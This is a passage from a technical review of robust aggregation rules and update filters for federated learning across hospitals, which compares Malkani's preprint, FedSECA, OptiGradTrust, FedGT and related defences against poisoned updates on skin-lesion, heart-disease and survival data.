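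The objection to complicated new rules is still reasonable for small federations. With four hospitals and one assumed attacker, the original Krum and Bulyan cannot be used, and the trimmed mean is the same as the median. A new formula that uses only the same four updates would still have to distinguish an attacker's update from that of a hospital with unusual patients.

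## A test of aggregation rules on real hospital splits

In a November 2026 preprint, Malkani tested eight aggregation rules on federations of real hospitals and regions: plain averaging (FedAvg), the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping. Each rule except Krum also has a version that weights hospitals by their number of training records. The study comprised 54,214 training runs, in which every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker.

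| Dataset | Clients | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-ISIC2019 | 6 | Classify skin lesions into eight diagnoses | Balanced accuracy |
| Fed-Heart-Disease | 4 | Detect heart disease from patient records | Accuracy |
| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | 6 | Rank breast-cancer patients by risk of death | Concordance index |

The concordance index is the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. Only the skin-lesion dataset contains images, so its results matter most here. The other two help check which findings depend on the particular federation.

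To make so many runs feasible, Malkani had the centres train only a linear classifier. Its inputs are features that a fixed, pretrained network extracts from each photograph.

### One centre with more than half of the images

The six skin-lesion clients are very unequal. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues list them as follows:

| Centre | Source | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospital Clínic de Barcelona | 9,930 | 53.4% |
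| 1 | Medical University of Vienna, first imaging system | 3,163 | 17.0% |
| 2 | Medical University of Vienna, second imaging system | 2,691 | 14.5% |
| 3 | Skin cancer practice in Queensland | 1,807 | 9.7% |
| 4 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York | 655 | 3.5% |
| 5 | Medical University of Vienna, third imaging system | 351 | 1.9% |

A weighted median sorts the centres' values for one parameter, adds up their data shares starting from the smallest value, and returns the value at which the total reaches 50%. Barcelona holds 53.4% of the data, and the other five centres together hold 46.6%. Wherever Barcelona's value falls in the order, the total stays below 50% until Barcelona's share is added and then passes it. The rule therefore returns Barcelona's update for every parameter, and the other centres have no effect on the model.

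The weighted geometric median has the same problem. Moving the result a distance $d$ away from Barcelona's update adds $0.534d$ to the weighted sum of distances that the rule minimises, and moving closer to the other five centres' updates subtracts at most $0.466d$. The sum is therefore smallest at Barcelona's update.

Malkani calls this a dictatorship. It can occur without an attacker, and it makes the shared model much worse for the other centres. Replacing weighted averaging with the weighted median or geometric median reduces balanced accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% at centre 1 and from 48.8% to 33.5% at the New York centre. These figures leave out any diagnosis with fewer than five test images at the centre. Checking the number of clients would not reveal the problem, because six clients are enough for either rule to tolerate one attacker.

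If Barcelona is hostile, the weighted median returns its update unchanged. Balanced accuracy then falls to between 11.7% and 12.6%, depending on the attack, which is close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight diagnoses.

With weighted centred clipping, every centre keeps some influence when all are honest, because their updates are close together. Under attack, the furthest a centre can move the aggregate is proportional to its share of the data. If $\tau$ is the clipping radius, Barcelona can move it by up to $0.534\tau$ at each clipping step, and the other five centres together by at most $0.466\tau$. The aggregate therefore moves at least $0.068\tau$ towards Barcelona's update at every step, as long as that update is more than $\tau$ away.

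A hospital can also lose all its influence when no hospital has a majority. In the heart-disease federation, Cleveland has 40.9% of the training records, Hungary 35.4%, Long Beach 17.5% and Switzerland 6.2%. Any two of the three larger hospitals together have more than half the weight, so the weighted median is always the middle value of those three. Switzerland can never determine the result, and Long Beach has as much control as Cleveland. This explains why Malkani measured an influence of 0.00 for Switzerland under this rule.

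*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) suggests, in theoretical work, a better way to count attackers, using their share of the clients or their share of the data, whichever is larger. A hostile client in Barcelona would then count as 53.4% instead of one sixth, which is more than a robust rule can be expected to handle.

Data shares are also easy to falsify. Malkani assumes that hospitals truthfully report how many records they have, but *FedSECA* gives every client equal weight because hostile clients may lie. The smallest skin-lesion centre could control the weighted median by claiming 18,247 images instead of 351.

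### The cost when nobody attacks

Malkani also ran every rule with only honest centres while the server guarded against one attacker. The skin-lesion results, in per cent, were:

| Rule | Equal weights, overall | Equal weights, worst centre | Data weights, overall | Data weights, worst centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
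| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 36.8 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Median | 44.3 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 33.5 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 37.8 | 49.0 | 33.6 |
| Krum | 23.2 | 17.7 | – | – |

With equal weights, centred clipping scores only 0.2 points below plain averaging, while the median scores 5.3 points below and Krum 26.4. Krum uses one centre's update in each round and never selected Barcelona's, so the classifier learned nothing directly from Barcelona's images, which make up more than half of the total.

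The measured loss from an aggregation rule depends on the baseline. Malkani describes equal-weight centred clipping as losing almost nothing when there is no attack, but this is relative to averaging with equal weights. Standard FedAvg weights hospitals by how much data they have, and it scores 54.8% on these images. A consortium that replaced it with equal-weight centred clipping would lose 5.4 points overall and 5.3 at its worst-served centre. Nearly all of that loss would come from no longer weighting hospitals by their data.

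A small drop in the overall score can accompany a larger drop at one centre. Weighted Multi-Krum scores 2.1 points below weighted averaging overall, but 9 points below it at the worst-served centre. It also gives the Queensland practice no influence.

*FedSECA* is an independent check because it used the same six centres but trained a whole neural network. Without an attack, plain averaging and centred clipping both had an F1 score of 0.77, followed by the trimmed mean (0.72), the geometric median (0.67) and Krum (0.22). The five rules rank in the same order in Malkani's equal-weight results. The performance lost without an attack is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of the frozen features.

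*FedSECA* proposes a newer rule in which clients vote on whether each parameter should rise or fall. In the same experiments, it had the best F1 score on the skin lesions when averaged over the tested attacks and the attack-free case (0.52), but it scored only 0.51 without an attack. A consortium using it would give up a third of its F1 score even if no attack ever occurred.

Robust rules do not always reduce clean accuracy. On the heart-disease records, the equal-weight median scored 72.8% and centred clipping 73.4%, compared with 70.9% for equal-weight averaging. On the survival data, centred clipping almost matched averaging, while the median scored 2.8 points lower and Krum 13 points lower. Krum selected the update from Canada, the smallest region with only 40 training patients, in almost three quarters of the rounds.

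### Which hospitals lose influence

Malkani divides each hospital's actual influence on the shared model by its nominal share to find out which hospitals the aggregation rule disadvantages. A value below 1 means that the rule gives the hospital less than its nominal share. With equal weights, each skin-lesion centre has a nominal share of one sixth.

The median and the geometric median reduce Barcelona's relative influence to 0.48 and 0.43, or about 7% to 8% of the total. The smallest Vienna centre's influence rises to between 1.56 and 1.67, more than a quarter of the total. Each of its 351 images then affects the model more than 90 times as much as each of Barcelona's 9,930. The ratio is already 28 under equal-weight averaging, so the robust rules roughly triple an existing imbalance.

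Local accuracy at the small Vienna centre rises from 76.6% with averaging to 91.3% with the geometric median, although the centre has only 88 test images. Overall balanced accuracy falls from 49.6% to 44.2%.

In the heart-disease federation, the smallest hospital, Switzerland, loses influence instead. It has 30 training patients and sends the most distant updates, and every robust rule reduces its influence, to between 0.49 and 0.66 of its nominal share with equal weights. Across all three datasets, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave less influence to hospitals whose updates were further from the rest. The results therefore do not support the conclusion that robust rules generally favour large hospitals or small ones.

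Reducing a hospital's influence does not necessarily worsen results for its patients. With equal weights, the median halved Switzerland's influence but raised accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. Switzerland has only 16 test patients, so a single diagnosis changes its accuracy by more than 6 points.

Barcelona's distant updates are also a problem for defences that account for sample size. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* argues that a large honest client should send a gradient close to most of the others, because more data means less random error. A distant update is then strong evidence of an attack if it comes from a large client, but could be noise if it comes from a small one. By that reasoning, Barcelona's random error should be about a fifth as large as the smallest Vienna centre's. But the larger skin-lesion centres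 sent more distant updates even when they were honest, so a server that followed this argument could mistake Barcelona for an attacker.

### Separating missing data from attack damage

When a hospital attacks, the federation suffers in two ways. It receives harmful updates, and it loses the honest updates that the hospital would otherwise have sent. To separate them, Malkani pairs each attacked run with a twin in which the attacking hospital is simply absent. If $S$ is the model's score, then

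$$S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attacked}} = (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{absent}}) + (S_{\text{absent}} - S_{\text{attacked}})$$

The first bracket is the loss of honest data. The second is the true attack damage, which is also the amount the hospitals could recover by identifying and excluding the attacker.

The table gives the losses on the skin lesions, in points, when the Barcelona site is the attacker. The figures exclude ALIE, an attack that keeps its malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones.

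| Rule | Missing data | Attack damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, equal weights | 10.6 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| Plain averaging, data weights | 15.9 | 17.6 | 33.5 |
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Median, data weights | 11.4 | 25.1 | 36.5 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 10.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Centred clipping, data weights | 15.6 | 16.1 | 31.7 |
| Trimmed mean, data weights | 12.1 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
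| Multi-Krum, equal weights | 13.5 | −2.0 | 11.5 |
| Krum | 7.2 | −5.7 | 1.5 |

The equal-weight median loses 11.3 points under attack, but the control shows that two thirds of that loss would have occurred if Barcelona had simply left the federation. With the weighted median, the attack itself causes most of the loss.

Attacks damage the weighted trimmed mean far less than the weighted median because the trimmed mean discards extreme values before taking a weighted average of the rest. Each centre counts once when values are discarded, so Barcelona's large share does not protect its extreme values.

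Negative attack damage means that the model did better with the attacker than without. In clean runs, Multi-Krum leaves out the Queensland practice. When it rejects a hostile update from Barcelona instead, it includes Queensland's update, and the model improves. Krum loses only 1.5 points in total, but its clean score was just 23.2%, which left little room for a larger drop.

Standard weighted averaging scores 54.8%. Switching to the equal-weight median lowers this by 10.5 points, losing Barcelona's honest data lowers it by another 7.5, and the attack lowers it by another 3.8, which leaves 33.0%. The largest loss comes from the defence itself, and neither column of the leave-out comparison includes it.

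The loss labelled "missing data" also depends on the aggregation rule, so the name is slightly misleading. When Cleveland is absent from the heart-disease federation, weighted averaging loses 1.9 points and the equal-weight median loses 19.1, although the same records are missing. With three hospitals left, the median takes the single middle value for each parameter instead of averaging the middle two. It also gives Switzerland's 30 patients as much weight as Hungary's 172.

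Malkani concludes that the apparent failure of equal-weight rules comes mostly from the loss of honest data. This is convincing for the skin lesions, where every rule loses at least 7 points without Barcelona, but less so for heart disease, because another rule could have avoided most of the loss.

Malkani also uses the leave-out runs to estimate what a hospital gains by taking part. When a skin-lesion centre is left out, the shared model scores up to 42 points lower on that centre's test patients than when the centre helps to train it. Under the weighted median, centres 1 to 5 lose at most 0.7 points by leaving, because their data had no effect on the model when they took part. However, a centre that left could still train a model on its own images. The 42 points measure only what it loses by using the others' model without contributing to it.

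### A mild attack that harms one hospital

On the heart-disease data, the attack that looked mildest on average did serious damage under some defences. In this version of ALIE, the attacker sends a value one standard deviation from the honest mean for every parameter. With equal-weight averaging, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points, which is within the 0.4-point margin of error. It fell by 9.5 points under the median, 10.0 under the weighted median and 8.6 under the geometric median.

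An example with one parameter shows how a median can make such an attack more effective. Suppose three honest hospitals again send −0.5, 1.0 and 2.6, with a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The attacker sends −0.23, about one standard deviation below that mean. The mean of all four values is 0.72, which is 0.32 below the honest mean. Their median is halfway between −0.23 and 1.0, or 0.38, which is 0.62 below the honest median. The attack therefore moves the median about twice as far as the mean.

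Averaging gives the attacker's value a quarter of the weight. The median ignores extreme values, but this attacker sends none, so its value becomes one of the middle two and determines half of the result.

This result qualifies the leave-out figures, which exclude ALIE. The median's attack damage of 3.8 points on the skin lesions therefore reflects only cruder attacks. On the heart-disease data, at least, a hospital that knew its consortium used the median could do more harm by keeping its updates close to those of the other hospitals.

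On the survival data, ALIE raised the overall concordance index by 7.4 points for Krum and by 1.0 to 2.9 points for every other rule, but it lowered the score of the worst-served region by 2.9 to 8.8 points. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the attack helped. The regional figures are very uncertain, however, because the survival test sets contain only 32 deaths in total, including one in Canada and two in Europe.

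### How far the skin-lesion results can be trusted

The preprint has a single author and is recent, so other groups have had little time to check it. Malkani wrote parts of the code with an AI coding tool, and reports reviewing all of it and comparing the results with FLamby's published baselines. The code and the protocol, which fixed the attacks in advance, are public. The study has so many training runs that chance differences between them are a minor concern, but it covers only three federations, and only one of them has images.

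Even the best rule reaches a balanced accuracy of only 54.8%, which is too low for clinical use. Malkani acknowledges that frozen features give lower accuracy than training the full network, but notes that the comparison is fair because every rule works with the same features. The agreement with *FedSECA* supports this for clean performance, but not for resistance to attack. The linear classifier has about 10,000 parameters, while a full network can have millions, and an attacker who can change all of them has many more ways to hide malicious changes.

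*FedSECA* gives some reason for concern on this point. With two hostile clients, neither of them Barcelona, centred clipping kept an F1 score of 0.71 under ALIE, but fell to 0.27 when the attackers enlarged their updates. It fell to 0.08 when they pushed each parameter against the direction of honest training, and to zero under an attack adjusted in every round. The clipping radius may partly explain these low scores. Centred clipping scored the same as plain averaging under ALIE, under label flipping and without an attack, which would happen if the radius were too large to clip much. Malkani chose the radius separately for each dataset. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they suggest that centred clipping works well only with a suitable radius.

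Another theoretical objection to centred clipping is that an update beyond the radius still pulls on the result with a fixed force, which leaves the result biased towards the attacker. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that reduces this bias with a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so that a very distant update has no pull. They report better robustness than competing methods on images of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. In a medical federation, such a rule could also remove all the influence of an honest hospital with very unusual patients, whereas centred clipping would leave it some.

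The attacks in Malkani's study also had fixed settings. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* adapts existing attacks to data that differ between clients and warns that poorly explored threat models may create a false sense of security. Fixing an attack in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever setting suits their argument, but a real attacker could look for a more effective one.

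The test is also limited because it treats centres 1, 2 and 5 as separate hospitals, although all three come from the university hospital in Vienna. Someone who compromised that hospital could control half of the clients, which hold a third of the images. No rule that needs an honest majority of clients could withstand this, and Malkani tested at most two attackers. Merging the Vienna centres would leave four hospitals, with 53.4%, 33.4%, 9.7% and 3.5% of the images, which is too few hospitals for the original Krum and Multi-Krum.

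The most important omission for patients is the sensitivity for melanoma, which appears in neither the main text nor the appendix and cannot be calculated from the published scores. A balanced accuracy of 49.4% over eight diagnoses could mean a melanoma sensitivity of zero, if the other seven sensitivities average 56%, or of 100%, if they average 42%. The study can therefore be used to rank rules by balanced accuracy, but not to determine which of them misses the fewest cancers.

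In the appendix, Malkani recalculated balanced accuracy for the worst-served centre using only diagnoses with at least ten test images at a centre, instead of five. This removed the smallest centre from the comparison but changed most figures by less than one point. With one attacker, the worst honest centre's score, averaged over the possible attackers, was 45.1% under equal-weight centred clipping, 39.2% under the median and 39.5% under weighted averaging.

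### Testing the recommendations

Malkani makes four recommendations for small consortia. The first is to check that a rule has enough clients before using it. This follows from the mathematics and does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. As Vienna shows, though, a consortium should count the organisations an attacker could take over, not the entries on the server's list.

The second recommendation is to keep data weights out of the step that filters updates. If a consortium wants weights, it should apply them after a selection that counts each hospital once, as the weighted trimmed mean does. Otherwise, Malkani recommends equal-weight centred clipping as the best overall compromise. The case against weighted medians is very strong when one hospital has more than half of the data, because that hospital alone then determines the median. The survival data suggest that weighting can be harmful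 even when no hospital has a majority. The largest region has 28.6% of the training patients, and when it attacked, weighting increased the damage from 8.7 to 14.1 points under centred clipping and from 3.6 to 7.9 under the median.

The heart-disease results point the other way. When Cleveland attacked, equal-weight centred clipping lost 20.2 points in total and the equal-weight median lost 18.8, while plain averaging with equal weights lost 15.4. The weighted versions of clipping and the median lost 14.2 and 8.8. Malkani recommends equal-weight centred clipping partly because its attack damage was at most 2.9 points when the largest hospital attacked on the heart and skin datasets. But patients are affected by the total loss, and when Cleveland attacked, that loss was larger with the recommended defence than with no defence. Averaged over all attackers and attacks on the heart data, the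 recommended defence reached 65.0%, barely above the 64.3% for equal-weight averaging.

For the skin lesion data, the choice between weighting centres by data and weighting them equally depends on how far the other centres trust Barcelona. With two attackers, neither of them Barcelona, weighted centred clipping lost 3.4 points from a clean score of 54.6%, and the equal-weight version lost 6.9 from 49.4%. When Barcelona was one of the two, the weighted version lost 34.0 points and the equal-weight version lost 19.1. On these figures, the weighted version has the higher expected score unless the chance that Barcelona is among the attackers is close to 50% or higher. A consortium would choose equal weights if it wanted to limit the worst case or cared most about its worst-served centre, which scored 44.5% with equal weights and 41.6% with data weights, averaged over all pairs of attackers.

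Applying the weights after selection avoids the dictatorship, but it assumes that hospitals report their numbers of records truthfully. An attacker whose update looks normal enough to pass selection could claim a million images and dominate the weighted average. The server would need to verify the numbers, or at least cap any one hospital's weight.

The third recommendation is to use leave-out controls when interpreting a test. They take little compute in a small federation and prevent a consortium from rejecting a working defence over a loss caused by missing data that no defence could have replaced. The total loss should be reported alongside them, because otherwise a rule that copes badly with a missing hospital will look better than it is.

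The last recommendation is to monitor results at each hospital, which would reveal both Barcelona's control of the weighted median and the seemingly mild attack on the heart data. The difficulty is again the small number of patients. New York's 15-point fall in balanced accuracy under the weighted median should be visible in its 164 test images, but an equal fall in sensitivity for one rare cancer probably would not be.

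## Filtering and scoring hospitals' updates

A filter scores each hospital's update before the server averages them, and excludes suspicious updates or gives them less weight. Krum and Multi-Krum use only the distances between updates. Other filters use more evidence and are meant to keep everything that honest hospitals contribute, which a median cannot do. However, a filter may wrongly exclude an honest hospital, and the model then cannot learn from that hospital's patients.

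Filters also differ in what the server must see or know:

| Method | What the server examines | Access to updates | Labelled images at the server | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance scoring | Distances between hospitals' models | Individual | None | Not needed if under half |
| Trusted reference | Similarity to an update that the server trains itself | Individual | A small clean set | Not needed |
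| Consistency scoring | Responses to artificial images | Individual | None | Must be known |
| Multi-signal trust score | Six properties of each update | Individual | A small clean set | Not needed |
| Group testing | Performance of groups of hospitals | Group averages only | A small clean set | Estimated |
| Sign voting | Direction of change in each parameter | Individual | None | Not needed if under half |

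### Distances between hospitals

An early filter for medical images came from Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022), in *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their method, distance-based outlier suppression, computes two distances between every pair of hospitals' models. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance picks up enlarged updates, and the cosine distance picks up differences in direction. Each hospital then has a list of its distances to all the others. A standard outlier detector rates how unusual each list is, and the server averages the ratings for the two distances into a score $r_k$. Hospital $k$ gets the weight

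$$p_k = \frac{e^{-r_k}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j}}$$

If five of six hospitals score 2 and the sixth scores 5, the sixth gets a weight of 1%, compared with 17% in an equal average. The hospital gets the same weight whether it is hostile or has an old scanner.

Alkhunaizi and colleagues divided a large set of chest X-rays evenly among ten simulated clients and averaged the AUROC over all rounds. When four clients sent a mixture of noise and enlarged parameters, the filter scored 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the median and 0.50 for plain averaging. Krum also scored 0.67 under this attack, but with no attack it scored 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the filter. The filter was the only rule that came within 0.01 of the best score in all five scenarios.

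On photographs of skin lesions divided unevenly among clients, the filter's AUROC stayed at about 0.70 when up to half of the clients were hostile and fell to 0.55 when 60% were. The paper reports no results for other rules on these images, so the experiment does not show that the filter handles heterogeneity better than a median would.

Most of the attacks were crude. The only optimised one was designed against Krum, and the attacker did not know which rule the server used. Alkhunaizi and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade two distances and an outlier detector at once, but they did not test this. The later DISBELIEVE attack exploits this kind of rule by keeping hostile updates close to honest ones. Alkhunaizi and colleagues also concentrated on untargeted attacks, partly because mislabelling a small part of one class did not reduce overall accuracy even with plain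 averaging. They acknowledge that such mislabelling would reduce accuracy for the affected class, which in a clinic could be melanoma.

### A trusted reference

Distances can show which hospitals disagree, but not which of them is right. A server with some labelled images of its own can train on them and use the resulting update $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ as a reference. FLTrust, a defence from 2021, works this way. Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, describe its trust score as the cosine of the angle between the two updates, with negative values set to zero:

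$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rVert}\right)$$

An update in the same direction as the reference scores 1, one at 60 degrees to it scores 0.5, and one at a right angle or beyond scores 0. An attacker who reverses an honest update will therefore usually lose all influence. The cosine does not depend on an update's length, so the server also has to limit that length.

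The score depends heavily on where the reference images come from. If they come from a general clinic, an honest update from a cancer referral centre may lie at a wide angle to the reference update and receive a low score. A small reference set may also lack some diseases. If a disease makes up 1% of the images, a random sample of 100 has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of containing no case of it. The server then has no examples to help it recognise useful training on that disease.

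### Consistency on artificial images

Lee, Gong and Kang (2024), in *Embedding Byzantine Fault Tolerance into Federated Learning via Consistency Scoring*, avoid the need for real images by using random noise. For each hospital, the server builds a network whose parameters are the hospital's update. It feeds $N$ noise images into this network and records the features, which are the numbers that the network computes just before its final classification layer. If $f_i^n$ are the features of hospital $i$ for noise image $n$, the similarity between hospitals $i$ and $j$ is

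$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos(f_i^n, f_j^n)$$

The server averages each hospital's similarity to all the others, excludes the $M$ hospitals with the lowest averages and gives the rest equal weight. $M$ is the number of attackers, and the server needs this number in advance.

The study used photographs of blood cells and ten clients with different numbers of images. In what Lee and colleagues call a targeted attack, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 80.06% to 19.47% as the share of attackers rose to 30%. With the filter, accuracy was still above 89.68%. In the untargeted attack, hostile clients sent random noise. A single attacker reduced accuracy to between 17% and 19% without the filter. With the filter, accuracy was about 65% to 70% even with three attackers.

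"Targeted" is a misleading name for the first attack, because a targeted attack should leave most diagnoses intact and this one ruined the whole model. The hostile clients train normally and then enlarge their own updates. The study also reports no attack success rate. The 89.68% is therefore evidence that the filter stops enlarged updates, but it is little evidence of how the filter handles backdoors or relabelled melanomas.

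Accuracy was about 20 points lower under noise, which suggests that the filter made mistakes. If it had excluded all three attackers in every round, the same seven honest clients would have remained in both experiments, and the type of attack would have made no difference. Because the filter always excludes exactly three clients when configured for three attackers, it also excludes an honest client for every attacker it misses.

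A real consortium would have to guess $M$. If the guess is too low, at least one hostile update enters the average, and if it is too high, the server excludes honest hospitals in every round. Giving the filter the correct $M$ removes both problems from the test. Doing so also weakens the claim that the filter does no harm when nobody attacks, because with $M = 0$ the filter excludes nobody and computes an equal-weight average. If a consortium set $M = 1$ as a precaution and nobody attacked, it would lose one honest hospital per round.

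The study's way of reporting accuracy may also make the filter look better than it is. One chart shows the maximum test accuracy, so a model that reached 90% in one round and finished at 40% would score 90%, although a hospital could not identify the best round without labelled test images. Using the maximum also raises the scores of undefended methods, but it raises scores most where accuracy varies most between rounds, as it could with a filter that sometimes lets an attacker through. The charts comparing results with and without the filter are labelled only "test accuracy", so it is unclear whether 89.68% is a peak or a final value.

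Uneven data across clients was a more serious problem. With 30% of clients sending noise and the data divided very unevenly, even the filtered methods struggled to stay above 30% accuracy. With nearly even data, the best of them reached 74% to 75%. The data was uneven only in the number of images per client.

### Six signals in one trust score

Karami and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade any single signal, so their system, OptiGradTrust, combines six. Three compare the update with others: its cosine similarity to the server's reference, its average similarity to the other hospitals' updates, and the share of parameters it moves in the same direction as the reference. A fourth is the update's length. A fifth is the error that a neural network trained on earlier honest updates makes when reconstructing the new one. Training this network requires updates known to be honest, which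 the experiments take from the first five rounds.

The sixth signal, the Shapley value, measures how much a hospital's update improves the model on the server's validation images. The improvement depends on which other updates the server has already added, so the method averages over random orders. Suppose the loss is 1.0 without any update, 0.8 with hospital A's alone, 0.9 with B's alone and 0.75 with both. A's update reduces the loss by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.175. B's is 0.075. One neural network then learns which signals matter, and another adjusts the resulting weights from round to round.

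The main test used brain scans from four stages of Alzheimer's disease, divided very unevenly among ten simulated clients. Three clients enlarged their updates tenfold. Over three runs, OptiGradTrust reached an average accuracy of 64.35%, compared with 64.32% for the geometric median. A fifth of the 6,983 scans were set aside for testing, so OptiGradTrust correctly classified, on average, less than half a scan more per run.

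Its detection F1 was 50.74%. A server that flagged all ten clients as hostile would have a precision of 30%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 46%.

On the same data, plain averaging, which has no defence, scored 64.30% when the attackers enlarged their updates twentyfold. This attack does too little damage to an undefended model to test whether a defence protects it, so the near-tie does not show that both defences work equally well.

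OptiGradTrust did much better in some other settings:

| Attack on the Alzheimer's scans | Runs | Plain averaging | OptiGradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of clients, updates enlarged 40 times | Not stated | 83.6% | 91.2% |
| 40% of clients, updates enlarged 20 times | 1 | 78.81% | 89.13% |
| 40% of clients, strong noise | 1 | 63.41% | 63.33% |
| 40% of clients, updates reversed | 1 | 66.38% | 65.21% |
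| 30% of clients, updates enlarged 10 times, even data | 1 | 66.30% | 65.21% |
| 30% of clients, updates enlarged 20 times | 3 | 64.30% | 64.35% |

Almost all of the ten-point gain in the second row came from the Shapley value. Without it, accuracy was 78.97%, about the same as plain averaging. This suggests that checking updates on validation images improved accuracy more than the other five signals did, at least in that one run. However, in what appears to be the same experiment, the clients' average trust scores all lay between 0.322 and 0.340. Weights that similar should give almost the same result as an equal-weight average, so the source of the gain is unclear.

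The highest accuracies in the study come from longer training. Averaged over five attacks on evenly divided scans, OptiGradTrust reached 96.61%, compared with 95.89% for FLGuard, an earlier defence by the same group, and 95.44% for FLTrust. This comparison has a single run per setting and leaves out plain averaging. It also lists FLAME at 92.90%, but it is unclear which method of that name was run, because the description mentions clipping and noise filtering while the cited paper is about training across multiple devices. When 30% of clients enlarged their updates tenfold on evenly divided scans, one table gives OptiGradTrust's accuracy as 96.92% and another as 65.21%. Karami and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of some later experiments to shorter local training, which may also explain this gap.

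Detection was good for conspicuous attacks and poor for the rest. With four hostile clients out of ten, F1 was 1.00 for enlarged updates and 0.84 for noise, but only 0.24 for flipped labels and 0.11 for reversed updates. Picking four clients at random would give an F1 of about 0.40. Enlarged updates are also easy to find without the full system. A version using only the cosine and the length had an F1 of 0.969, compared with 0.974 for all six signals.

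The learned weights helped when clients behaved honestly for 12 rounds and then attacked. Detection F1 after the change was 61.7%, compared with 36.4% when the six signals were weighted equally. Accuracy was 64.3% with both versions and with plain averaging, so the better detection made no measurable difference to diagnosis. OptiGradTrust took 8.8% longer in total than plain averaging and needed 18.6 GB of graphics memory instead of about 4.2 GB. In the repeated experiments, it gave more consistent results between runs and identified suspected attackers better, but the evidence for higher accuracy comes mainly from individual runs with greatly enlarged updates.

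Results on a second set of scans, from 376 people, are inconclusive. Plain averaging scored slightly higher than OptiGradTrust under three of four attacks, but the test set had only about 87 scans, and all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Karami and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and do not claim that it is ready for clinics.

### Testing groups of hospitals under encryption

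None of these filters works as described if encryption hides the individual updates. In secure aggregation, hospitals typically hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server can compute only the total. FedGT, the method of Xhemrishi and colleagues, is based on a way of screening for infections in which a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests the mixture. A single negative test clears everyone in the group.

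Their smallest example has five hospitals in two overlapping groups. Hospitals 1, 2 and 4 form one group, and hospitals 2, 3 and 5 form the other. Each group encrypts its updates separately, so the server sees two averages, which it tests on its own labelled images. If only the first group performs badly, the server can rule out hospitals 2, 3 and 5, which leaves hospitals 1 and 4 as suspects. If both groups perform badly, hospital 2 is the simplest explanation because it belongs to both, but there could also be one attacker in each group. Using more groups narrows down the possibilities.

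Overlapping groups can reveal a single hospital's update. If one group contains hospitals 1, 2 and 3 and another contains hospitals 1 and 2, the server could subtract one sum from the other to obtain hospital 3's update. In their experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues arrange 15 clients in eight groups of four so that no combination of the group results isolates fewer than four clients. This gives weaker privacy than ordinary secure aggregation, which would combine the updates of all 15.

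The server measures how well each group's model performs on 100 validation images and summarises the weights of the model's final layer in one number. It clusters the groups by these two values, accepts the cluster with the best average performance as clean and treats all other groups as contaminated. It then calculates how likely each client is to be hostile, allowing for errors in the group tests. One version of FedGT estimates the number of attackers and excludes that many clients, starting with those most likely to be hostile. The other excludes every client whose likelihood of being hostile exceeds a threshold.

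The test on skin lesions is unusually relevant to clinical safety. The researchers took the six clients of Fed-ISIC2019 and repeatedly halved the largest until they had 15. Hostile clients relabelled their melanomas as moles. The outcome is the share of melanomas in the test set that the shared model calls moles, followed here by balanced accuracy in brackets:

| Hostile clients | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold |
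|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% (63.3%) | 21.7% (65.0%) | 16.1% (62.9%) | 15.9% (60.7%) |
| 1 | 25.4% (62.0%) | 23.3% (63.2%) | 17.0% (63.3%) | 17.7% (62.2%) |
| 3 | 30.5% (61.9%) | 29.3% (62.6%) | 18.7% (62.9%) | 19.1% (58.5%) |
| 5 | 38.7% (60.3%) | 38.5% (61.7%) | 22.7% (61.4%) | 17.7% (54.9%) |

Without a defence, five hostile clients raised the number of melanomas misclassified as moles from about 26 in 100 to 39 in 100. Balanced accuracy fell by only 3 points, so the attack would have been hard to detect from that metric. The geometric median barely helped, whereas FedGT reduced the number to 23 or 18 in 100.

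The first row shows that FedGT also changed the model when there were no malicious clients to exclude. The share of melanomas misclassified as moles fell from 25.9% to about 16%, so the server must have removed honest clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that two of the clients have such unusual data that they bias the model towards certain diagnoses. The clustering method probably contributed too, because the index they used for these images is, as they note, not effective at recognising when all groups belong in a single cluster.

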